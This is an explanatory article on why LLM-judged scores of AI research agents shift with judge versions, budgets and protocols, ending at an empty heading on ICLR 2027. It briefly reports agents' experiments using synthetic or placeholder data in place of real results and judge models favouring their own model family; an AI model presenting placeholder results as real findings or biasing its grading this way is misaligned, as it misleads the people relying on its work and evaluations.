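# Why open-ended ML research scores resist comparison across models and time

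## What does a score for open-ended machine learning research consist of?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, write code, run experiments and write up results. Companies and academics now give such agents machine learning research tasks, and they score the output. Some of these tasks are open-ended, meaning that the agent chooses at least part of the question, the method or the measure of success, and there is no answer key. The agent produces a proposal or a paper, sometimes with code and logs. A second language model, called the judge, usually marks this output against a rubric, but sometimes human experts, called reviewers, mark it instead. The evaluators then average the marks over all the tasks and publish a number such as 4.7 out of 10.

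Some research tasks have an answer key, which open-ended tasks lack. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses the work of human researchers as the key. It keeps the datasets, baseline methods and evaluation scripts from five prominent 2025 papers, but removes the new method each paper introduced. The agent tries to invent its own. A script measures how well the agent's method works and divides the result by the original method's result, so 1.0 means that the agent matched the human researchers. Running the script again in 2030 on the same files should give very nearly the same number.

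Much of research is not like this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that an agent cannot choose good hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by optimizing a fixed metric. A question that nobody has answered also has no reference answer to grade against. A judge's opinion is not a reliable substitute for the missing measurement. In *MLRC-Bench*, which uses machine learning competitions with objective metrics, a language model's assessment of how innovative the agents' methods were did not match how well those methods performed.

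So only the rubric's wording and the judge's interpretation of it determine what a score means. Some of that wording refers to things that change over time. If a rubric rewards a "significant advance over existing research", the same paper should score lower once the field has caught up with it.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave their score a firmer basis. They asked scientists to name the conditions that a follow-up to their own paper must meet, and turned these conditions into specific questions about each submission. But a language model still answers the questions. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents passed under the strict rule, so the main score is zero for all nine agents and cannot rank them.

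### How MLR-Bench produces a number

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes every step visible. Its 201 tasks come from workshops at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Each task is little more than a call for papers. One invites work on trust in language models and lists topics such as explainability and error correction. The agent picks a topic and goes through four stages: an idea of at most 200 words, a proposal of about 2,000 words, experiments, and a paper.

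Chen and colleagues wrote MLR-Agent, a deliberately simple scaffold (the software around the model). The model under test writes the idea, the proposal and the paper, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the experiments for every model. A score for OpenAI's o4-mini therefore partly measures Claude Code's performance.

Two judges, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro-Preview and Anthropic's Claude-3.7-Sonnet, mark each output separately, and the benchmark reports the average. They give a finished paper marks from 1 to 10 for clarity, novelty, soundness and significance, and then an overall mark. An overall 6 or 7 means a good paper that suits a reputable conference, with some reservations, and Chen and colleagues treat 6 as the acceptance threshold. The rubric lets any single weakness pull down the overall mark, so it is not the mean of the other four. The papers written with o4-mini averaged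 7.65 for clarity and 3.95 overall.

Ideas and proposals were scored on 201 tasks, but the whole path from task to paper was scored on only ten, which were picked by hand and mostly concern trustworthy AI. On these ten, the agent averaged 4.70 with Claude-3.7-Sonnet, 3.95 with o4-mini and 3.75 with Gemini-2.5-Pro-Preview. Low marks were deserved, because in a test of Claude Code's experiments on ten tasks, eight of the ten sets of results used synthetic or placeholder data.

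Chen and colleagues then checked the judge against ten experts who had reviewed for major conferences. Two experts read each generated paper and its code and applied the same rubric. The team measured how far the judge's marks were from a reviewer's, and how far the two reviewers' marks were from each other. They compared the two sets of gaps with a Mann–Whitney U test, which detects whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another. The gaps did not differ significantly for any of the five marks, and the team concluded that the judge agrees with an expert about as well as two experts agree with each other.

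This is decent evidence for using the judge, but it has limits. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and when reviewers' scores vary widely, a judge can score consistently lower than they do without the test detecting it. On soundness, the judge averaged 3.73 and the reviewers 4.42. The check also covers only the judge versions tested, where a version means one exact release used with a stated prompt and settings.

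### The parts of the number

It helps to write a published score S as a sum:

S = Q − J + B + P + e

Q is the quality of the outputs the agent would produce under a reference budget and protocol, as a reference judge would mark them. J is the judge's severity, meaning how much lower this judge marks the same outputs on average than the reference judge does, so it has a minus sign. B is the effect of the compute budget, which consists of the time, tokens, money, hardware and number of attempts allowed to the agent. P covers the rest of the protocol: the tasks, the scaffold, the materials shown to the judge, the rubric and the way of averaging. The last term, e, is noise from the luck of which tasks are in the set, the agent's variation between runs and the judge's inconsistency.

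B differs from J in that a bigger budget may produce papers that really are better, in which case the score should rise. A reader would still be wrong to credit the rise to the model.

A report publishes S and leaves the reader to guess at the rest. Subtracting one report's score from another's gives:

S₂ − S₁ = (Q₂ − Q₁) − (J₂ − J₁) + (B₂ − B₁) + (P₂ − P₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

That leaves one known number and five unknown differences. The 4.70 from MLR-Bench and the results of Kirgis and colleagues are a real example. Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to grade an agent's attempts at the same research questions, and the overall marks were 2 and 1 out of 6. MLR-Bench's papers cost between $1.15 and $2.40 each, while Kirgis and colleagues allowed six days and $3,000 in model fees for each paper. Because the tasks, scaffolds and scales also differ, and language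 models graded the MLR-Bench papers while people graded the others, nobody could work out Q₂ − Q₁ from these scores.

A natural response is to run more tasks. This helps with e and with nothing else. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out the statistics for chatbot benchmarks, where the same structure applies. Suppose an evaluator runs n tasks, collects m outputs per task, and scores every output with K judges drawn from a panel of L. The variance of the average score is then

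a/n + b/(nm) + c/(nmK) + (d/K) × (L − K)/(L − 1)

where a is the variance between tasks, b the variance between outputs on the same task, c the leftover variance and d the variance in severity between judges. The first three terms shrink as n grows. The last does not contain n at all. It falls only when more judges take part, and reaches zero when the whole panel does.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions marked from 1 to 10, they found that the three noise terms for GPT-5.2 have a combined standard deviation of about 0.13 points, while the choice of a single judge from a panel of five contributes about 0.58. Using a hundred times as many questions would cut the first figure to about 0.01 but leave the second unchanged. A single judge drawn at random disagreed with the full panel about which of five models was best in roughly half of the trials, and increasing the answers per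 question from five to fifty made no difference.

### When severity cancels

If the same judge version scores both systems, J₂ equals J₁ and the judge's severity cancels out of the difference. Even a judge that is far too harsh or far too lenient does not distort the comparison, provided it is equally severe towards both systems. If it is harsher on one than on the other, which statisticians call an interaction between judge and system, part of the judge's effect remains in the difference.

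In MLR-Bench, Chen and colleagues also ran AI Scientist-v2, a rival scaffold, on the ten tasks with o4-mini as its model. These are the overall marks from each judge.

| System | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Agent with o4-mini | 2.20 | 5.70 | 3.95 |
| MLR-Agent with Gemini-2.5-Pro-Preview | 2.30 | 5.20 | 3.75 |
| MLR-Agent with Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 3.50 | 5.90 | 4.70 |
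| AI Scientist-v2 with o4-mini | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4.25 |

The Gemini judge scores the three MLR-Agent rows 2.4 to 3.5 points lower than the other judge does, but it gives AI Scientist-v2 a score 1.5 points higher, so it is not consistently the more severe judge. When both scaffolds use o4-mini, AI Scientist-v2 leads MLR-Agent by 2.8 points under Gemini and trails by 2.2 under the other judge. The published average gives AI Scientist-v2 a lead of 0.3 points.

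Ten tasks and two judges are too few to establish why this happened, but Claude-3.7-Sonnet may have favoured its own work. It ran the experiments inside MLR-Agent and was also the judge that preferred MLR-Agent. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar result on MT-Bench, where a small Qwen model tied for first place when it was the judge, although the panel ranked it last.

A judge's severity can also depend on the kind of output. On research ideas, the Gemini judge was slightly more lenient than the Claude judge, giving o4-mini 8.29 against 7.92. But those scores came from an earlier release of the Gemini judge, so the judge version changed along with the kind of output.

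### Which comparison, and how strong a claim

People use these scores for two kinds of comparison. One compares several models at a single date. An evaluator can then run every model on the same tasks with the same budget and judge version, so J, B and P largely cancel, leaving noise and any interaction. They do not cancel this way between two separate reports from the same month, because the judges and budgets were chosen independently.

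The other comparison is between dates, and every claim that research ability has risen or fallen by some amount depends on it. The terms of a score tend to change together over time. Budgets grow, scaffolds improve, and providers retire old judges. Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that a replacement judge may shift all the marks, reorder the outputs or stop distinguishing between them.

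Educational testers faced this problem much earlier. The 1985–86 results of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks American pupils, suggested that reading had declined substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) tried to explain this pattern in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*. Education Week (1988) reported that the US Education Department planned studies to validate the test's administration. Beaton later summarized the lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure," which remains a guiding rule for the assessment, according to the National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017).

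Claims also differ in what they require of a score. The least demanding claims are about rank order, for instance that agent A does better research than agent B. A shared judge with no interaction is enough to support such a claim, however severe the judge is.

A claim about the size of a difference also requires a point to mean the same amount everywhere on the scale. MLR-Bench's rubric does not ensure that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 7 to 8, and most of its descriptions cover two scores at once. Saying that one agent improved twice as much as another assumes that the steps are equal.

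The hardest claims to support are about absolute level, such as the claim that agents now write publishable papers. The judge's severity cannot cancel out here, because there is only one score and it includes J. The Claude judge gave the best MLR-Agent system 5.90, just under the acceptance threshold of 6, while the Gemini judge gave it 3.50, well below the threshold.

A judge can look well validated and still be useless for this last purpose. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models mark student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points in severity. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a judge can rank essays about as well as the others while marking them all 200 points lower.

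### A 5.6 and a 5.2

In an invented example, a laboratory gives an agent a set of open-ended research tasks in 2025, and the judge model's marks average 5.6 out of 10. In 2026 a newer agent attempts the same tasks under the same rubric and averages 5.2. By then the provider has withdrawn the old judge, so the laboratory uses a newer one. The laboratory has also changed the compute budget.

The score fell by 0.4. Ignoring the budget and noise, quality rose by 0.6 if the new judge is one point more severe than the old one, but fell by 0.9 if the new judge is half a point more lenient. Either shift would be small compared with the gaps between MLR-Bench's two judges. The budget also affects the estimated change in quality, by an amount that cannot be determined from the two scores.

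Is the 2026 agent worse at research than the 2025 agent? What would the laboratory need to have kept from 2025 to find out?

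## How far do scores move when the judge model is replaced?

The laboratory in the invented example could have measured the effect of its new judge by having the old and new versions score the same papers. Any difference beyond ordinary noise would be judge drift, a change in the scores of identical outputs caused by a change in the judge. Several groups ran such tests in 2026. Many of the shifts they measured were large enough to create or hide a fall of 0.4 points, and the judges also differed in ways other than severity.

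### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a short formula:

s = g(w·z + b)

Here s is the score, and z lists the judge's impressions of a paper on separate criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, so w·z is a weighted total. The offset b shifts that total by the same amount for every paper. The function g converts the result to a score on the published scale, with higher totals giving higher scores.

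If a new version of the judge changes only b, it scores every paper higher or lower by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. This shift is the simplest form of the severity term J.

If a new judge model weights the criteria differently, the ranking of papers can change. Suppose one paper earns 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while another earns 4 and 8. A judge that weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 gives them 6.8 and 5.2. A new version with the weights reversed gives them 5.2 and 6.8. The papers have swapped places, but an evaluator who checked only the average would see no drift, because it is 6.0 both times. No table converting old scores to new ones can fix this, because two papers with the same old score may have different new ones.

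If g becomes flatter, the judge gives nearly the same mark to papers with quite different totals, and in the extreme case it gives every paper the same mark.

Researchers can't observe w or z directly, so they have to infer the kind of change from patterns in the scores. A single upgrade can involve more than one kind of change.

### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang assembled 348 research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions of 2022 to 2026. Reviewers had already scored these for soundness and identified their weaknesses. The judges were downloadable open-weight models, so the team could fix the exact files of each version. They compared Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2, using the same rubric.

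The table covers 220 of the proposals, or 300 for Mistral. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD), which express each change relative to how much scores normally vary between proposals.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Part of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, within the margin of error | 39% | 26% |
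| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Qwen's change was mostly a moved origin, since the new version was more lenient towards weak, middling and strong proposals alike.

Gemma's average score shifted only slightly because larger changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than the previous version on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the best third. The upgrade would therefore lower the scores of an agent that writes weak papers and raise those of an agent that writes strong ones. Gemma 4's scores also correlated better with the reviewers' soundness scores than those of any of the other five judges (0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35). So even a clearly better judge can make new scores incomparable with old ones.

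After the switch to Mistral-Small 3.2, 93% of the proposals received the same score, so the choice of a top 30% depended largely on how ties were broken. The model still wrote a specific critique of each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. When the same version reviewed computer code, it was 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor but used the scale normally. Approving a judge version on one prompt and task therefore doesn't establish that it is reliable on others.

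### How much would change without a new version?

Some of the turnover in the top 30% would occur without an upgrade, because a judge does not repeat its own scores exactly. Zhang and Yang measured this by having each version score the proposals a second time. The two Qwen versions changed 24% and 29% of their own top 30%, the two Gemma versions 24% and 11%, and Mistral-Small 3.1 changed 38%. When all six versions were compared on the same 220 proposals, the upgrades replaced between 34% and 52% of the top 30%. This exceeded the turnover from rescoring alone by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

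Judges hosted by a provider also have a noise floor. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent 52,988 requests to hosted models, having set their pass marks in advance. In one test, a judge ranked ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. When they resent 100 identical requests a day later, the full ranking was the same in only 78 cases, below the pass mark of 99.

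Zhu and Zhang repeated the same requests several times within a day and across two days. Rankings matched in 80.5% of cases on the same day and 80.0% across days, so the silent overnight update they first suspected was probably not the cause. The mismatches more likely arise because providers process many users' requests together, and the grouping slightly alters the arithmetic inside the model. Four providers showed similar instability, and none of the technical information returned with the answers predicted it.

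These figures exaggerate the problem for research papers. Many of the arithmetic solutions were nearly tied, so a tiny disturbance could reorder them. In the replay test, 98.6% of pairs kept their order and the top candidate stayed the same 95% of the time. Papers of clearly different quality should be more stable. Still, an evaluator who sees a ranking change after a judge upgrade needs to know how often the ranking would have changed without the upgrade.

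### Would the same information close the gap?

Two versions of a judge model may disagree because the newer one has more knowledge. For example, its training data may include later research, which would help it recognize that an idea is old. Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals it was tested on, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. If knowledge explains the disagreement, giving both versions the same facts should reduce it.

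Zhang and Yang had a separate model write a packet of neutral facts about each proposal, and gave the same packet to both versions of Qwen and both of Gemma. The gap shrank by 0.06 SD, indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out an effect of 0.14 SD or more. Control packets, which contained general background and nothing about the proposal, shrank the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 SD. So any small effect of the packets came from adding text in that format, not from the facts.

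The team next gave the judge models short lists of a proposal's actual defects. These lists narrowed the gap between the Qwen versions but did not help in a follow-up test on Mistral. When the team instead supplied a list of defects from a different proposal, Qwen 3.5 lowered its marks for sound proposals by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 by only 0.30.

This is good evidence that a few shared facts will not make two versions agree. It is weaker evidence that knowledge has no effect on agreement, because the neutral packets covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had confirmed, and the defect lists about 29%. A complete list written by an expert might increase agreement more, but nobody has tried it on these proposals.

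### Twenty models review the same conference papers

The largest shifts come from commercial models. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027. The models wrote their reviews between 8 and 15 November 2026, before the conference had announced any decisions, so none could have memorized the outcome. They rated each paper on the conference's own form, from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). A model's accept share is the fraction of papers it rated 3 or 4.

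On 183 randomly drawn submissions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62%, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%, a fall of 52 points. On 60 submissions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%, a fall of 53 points. Across both comparisons, 127 papers moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Noise cannot explain these shifts, because when Guo reran each of the four models on about two dozen papers, between one and five papers changed verdict.

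If an evaluator had reported the share of papers accepted and switched the judge from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, research ability would have appeared to collapse, even though the papers were identical. No standard correction would have fixed the comparison, because the size of the gap depended on the papers. The gap was 68 points on Guo's main sample of 24 submissions, 44 points on another 57, and 14 points on 21 papers from the previous year's conference.

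The ranking of papers was more stable than the share accepted. Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On the 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, even though the accept shares differed by 44 points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. Changing the version seems mainly to have shifted the scores up or down together, with some change in the order of papers.

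OpenAI's small Luna models show the opposite pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna both had an accept share of 0% on the main sample, but their percentiles correlated at only 0.10, so they ranked the papers almost independently. The correlation is a rough estimate because there were so few papers, but it shows why matching accept shares are not enough to establish that two judges agree.

The ratings almost always distinguished poorly between papers. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample. It also gave a 1 or 2 to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences. Asking for a percentile helped somewhat. On papers from ICLR 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, but with percentiles, an accepted paper ranked above a rejected one about 66% of the time.

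### Can better instructions remove the drift?

In the standard instructions, Guo told the model that most submissions are not accepted and that it should neither inflate nor deflate its scores. Guo then tried removing this advice, replacing it with an explicit acceptance rate, and changing the system prompt (the background instructions that the client software gives the model).

| Instructions | Opus 4.6 accept share | Opus 5.5 accept share |
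|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 12% |
| Without the advice on calibration | 95% | 21% |
| With the statement that about 30% of papers are accepted | 92% | 12% |
| With a one-line system prompt | 57% | 12% |

Even when told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92%. On the papers that both versions reviewed, the gap stayed between 43 and 79 points under all four sets of instructions. The prompt and client do affect the score, and for Opus 4.6 the client's system prompt alone shifted it by about 25 points. But none of these changes closed the gap between the two versions, and keeping the prompt and client fixed does not stop scores from drifting.

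### Does the new judge find more faults or punish them more?

The judge reviews a paper in two stages, first writing a critique and then turning it into a rating. To separate these stages, Guo removed every score and recommendation from the critiques. Each version of the judge then rated both its own critiques and the other version's, without seeing the paper.

The share of 79 papers that Opus accepted fell by 51 points between versions, from 65% with Opus 4.6 to 14% with Opus 5.5. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the share by 35 points, averaged over the two scorers. Having Opus 5.5 rate the same critiques raised it by 14 points, so Opus 5.5 was the more lenient scorer on this test. The remaining 30-point fall arises because both versions accepted fewer papers when they saw only their own critiques than in their full reviews, and the difference was larger for Opus 4.6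 (28% versus 65%) than for Opus 5.5 (7% versus 14%).

The critiques mattered even more for Gemini, where they accounted for 51 points of a 71-point fall. They accounted for only 4 points of a 25-point fall between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

To test whether Opus 5.5 simply uses harsher language, Guo had another model rewrite the Opus critiques in neutral words while keeping every technical point. With GPT-6.1 Sol as an outside scorer, the effect of the critiques was 35 points before the rewriting and 24 after. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against 30 of the papers and found support in the text for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's.

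Much of the fall therefore comes from a judge that finds more faults, and most of those faults seem to be real, although the checker was also a language model. This complicates treating severity as a fixed offset, because z in the formula has changed along with b. Zhang and Yang saw something similar in their open-weight judges. Among proposals whose score moved by at least one point, the substance of the critique stayed the same in only 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral.

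Guo's result also depends on what the judge is given. When the judge had the paper as well as the critique, Opus 5.5 became the harsher judge by 14 points. Changing the materials given to the judge could therefore reverse which version is harsher.

A judge's memory of papers can also distort scores, particularly when it compares an agent's papers with published human ones. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the ICLR 2026 papers it reported recognizing, while its record on similar papers predicted about five acceptances. Opus 5.5 also recognized many papers and could name their first authors from the titles, but it accepted those papers at its usual rate.

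None of this establishes which version judges research better. Guo registered tests of whether the models' percentiles predict acceptance and whether Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 predict it equally well. The tests will use the conference's real decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

### Are newer judges always harsher?

Other evidence contradicts the common belief, which Guo's results fit, that each new generation of judges is harsher than the last. Zhang and Yang tested two pairs of commercial models in addition to their three open-weight pairs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, averaging 5.25 against 5.96 on 48 proposals. DeepSeek's larger v4-pro was more lenient than its v4-flash, averaging 5.48 against 4.75 on the same proposals. The two shifts go in opposite directions, and each is about 0.7 points, nearly twice the fall in the invented example.

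Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of judge versions on student essays. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 on the 1,000-point scale, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its pupils' scores fall sharply even if their writing had not changed.

| Source | Material | Stricter | More lenient | Small or unclear change |
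|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Yang | Research proposals | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sunkavalli | Student essays | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Guo | Conference papers | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The table counts a change in Guo's main sample as small if the accept share moved by 12 points or less. The belief that newer judge models are stricter is false as a general rule, since five of the 21 changes went clearly towards leniency. It is better supported for recent commercial models that review machine learning papers, where Guo found six large falls in the accept share and no large rise. But three of those six falls compare different Gemini 4 models with the same predecessor, so they are not independent evidence.

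Zhang and Yang suggest that whether a newer version of a judge scores higher or lower depends on what the old version got wrong. Qwen 3.5 had scored sound proposals too low, so a better version was more lenient. Gemma 3 had scored flawed proposals too high, so a better version was stricter on them. If this is right, an evaluator cannot tell from a release date alone which way to adjust an old score.

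A newer judge is not reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges on four sets of questions with human answers. Of 18 steps from one judge to the next, only two brought an accuracy gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both came from moving from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter one, which raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons.

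None of the MiniMax releases was reliably more accurate than the one before. On another test set, the largest Qwen3 model scored 77% and the smallest 78%. An evaluator who has seen one upgrade improve a judge therefore has little reason to expect the same from the next. Even two judges with similar accuracy may not be equivalent, since they can make different mistakes.

### Judges from different families

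Comparing agents at a single date avoids the problem of old and new judge versions, but reports often use judges from different companies. On Zhang and Yang's proposals, switching to a judge from another model family moved the average score by as much as 1.6 SD and replaced 40% to 77% of the proposals in the top 30%. These changes were usually larger than those from upgrading the judge within a family.

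Judges can also disagree about the gap between two agents, which matters more for a comparison than disagreement about the average. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, gave 15 research proposals to four systems that write papers automatically. They added papers that FARS, a commercial system, had written from the same proposals. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored all 75 papers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for FARS and three of the other systems.

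| System | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 2.14 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Data-to-Paper | 1.87 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| AI Scientist-v1 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three judges rank FARS first, but its lead over AI Scientist-v1 is 1.47 points under Gemini and Claude and only 0.27 under GPT-5.4. A report that used a single judge could therefore show a large gap or a modest one, depending on the judge.

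Ravideshik and Kejriwal report a correlation of 0.907 between the Gemini and Claude scores, and of about 0.32 between GPT-5.4's scores and each of the other two. The high correlation mostly reflects agreement that FARS is better than the other four systems, because Gemini and Claude gave nearly every paper from those four the lowest possible score. It is therefore weaker evidence that automated review is reliable than Ravideshik and Kejriwal take it to be. Among the 15 FARS papers alone, the correlation between the published Gemini and Claude scores is only about 0.17. This is a rough estimate from few papers, but it doesn't support using these judges to compare good papers with one another.

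Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the effect on a larger scale. Five judges voted on the same 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The team then ranked nine chatbots by each judge's votes. The best two judges ordered two of the 36 pairs of chatbots differently from the ranking based on human votes. The worst judge, GPT-6 Luna, did so for 15 pairs, but its reasoning was switched off, which may have hurt its performance.

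Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 contests to find the human favourite in 22 of the 23 pairs where people had a clear preference. GPT-6 Luna failed to settle on the human favourite in 16 of those pairs, even with as many as 100 contests each. The larger Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the voters less than Haiku did, but lower agreement does not make them worse judges, because voters may reward style over correctness.

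### Do judges favour related models?

If a judge gives higher scores to models from its own family, its severity no longer cancels out when models are compared. Such favouritism is hard to measure, since a judge may often choose its own family's answers simply because they are good.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that a common measure of favouritism had this flaw, as it correlated at 0.95 with how good each family's answers were. They corrected it by holding the answers fixed and comparing judges. For example, they tested whether answers from Google's Gemma 2 won more often when Gemma was the judge than when other models were. All four families they tested showed favouritism, which raised their win rates by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This may be partly because judges prefer text they would have been likely to write. The effect shrank by 61% when the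 team accounted for how probable the answers were under each judge model, though they do not claim this proves the cause.

In Han and Kim's results, only some judges favoured their own company's models. Compared with human voters, and with how each judge treated other companies' models, Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models by 17 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 19. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was 14 points harder on Anthropic's models. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models and strongly favoured Anthropic's. Excluding judges from the agent's company is therefore not enough to remove favouritism, and an evaluator has to measure each judge's preferences.

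That study used human votes as the standard, so its figures may reflect differences in taste as well as bias. Favouritism may also be weaker or stronger for research papers than for chatbot answers, because the scaffold shapes much of a paper's structure and style.

### Does averaging several judges help?

Averaging helps most when judges make independent mistakes. If each of nine judges is usually right and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will almost always be right, but language models tend to make the same mistakes.

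Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters on questions about whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges with an average error correlation of φ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 questions (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on fewer than one question.

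Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same Qwen3 model on one test. For the smallest model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Sunkavalli found the same on essays, where repeated scoring made a judge's average more stable but did not change how severely it scored.

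Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate before deciding. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points when a weak judge debated a strong one. But their software counted some unreadable answers as votes for the first option without recording how often, so they do not attribute the gain to the debate.

When an evaluator does not know which judge to trust, a mixed panel still gives some protection against choosing a bad one. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of all five judges ordered four of the 36 pairs of chatbots differently from the human ranking. That was worse than the best two judges, which differed on two pairs, but better than the other three.

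Two judges can agree and both be wrong. Han and Kim tested accepting a conclusion only when two judges from different companies shared it. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of GPT-6 Luna's mistakes, but left a conclusion for only 8 of 23 comparisons. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with each other far more often, but each made one mistake, and it was the same one. Without the human votes, nobody could have told that this shared conclusion was wrong.

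Results also depend on which judges are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that represented all families equally. Two reports that each average three judges are therefore comparable only if they use the same judges.

A panel of judges doesn't prevent drift over time either. If a provider replaces one of three judges with a version that is 1.5 points harsher, the panel's average falls by 0.5 points, which is more than the fall in the invented example. If all three judges become harsher, averaging does not remove the shift they share.

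## Can human reviewers provide a fixed standard?

Having people score the papers avoids relying on judge models that companies can change or withdraw, but the reviewer pool (the people from whom an evaluation draws its reviewers), the rating forms and the rules still change from one round to the next. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning conferences, which often publish their scores and sometimes run experiments on their own reviewing.

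### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the second experiment as the conference's chairs and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They picked papers at random, assigned each twice the usual number of reviewers, and split the reviewers into two groups that did not know about each other.

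| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. In 24 cases in 2021, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. They agreed even less about which papers deserved a talk or other special attention. When one committee chose a paper for this, the other left it out 89% of the time.

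Some of this disagreement is about papers near the threshold. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses and stood by the original decision in 45%. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other had missed.

A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence about an agent's paper. Disagreement between committees is part of the noise term e and averages out over many papers, but a change in reviewers' severity would not. These experiments could not have detected such a change, because both committees came from the same year's pool. If every reviewer in 2021 had been a point harsher than in 2014, the two committees would still have agreed about as often.

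### Agreement at ICLR 2027

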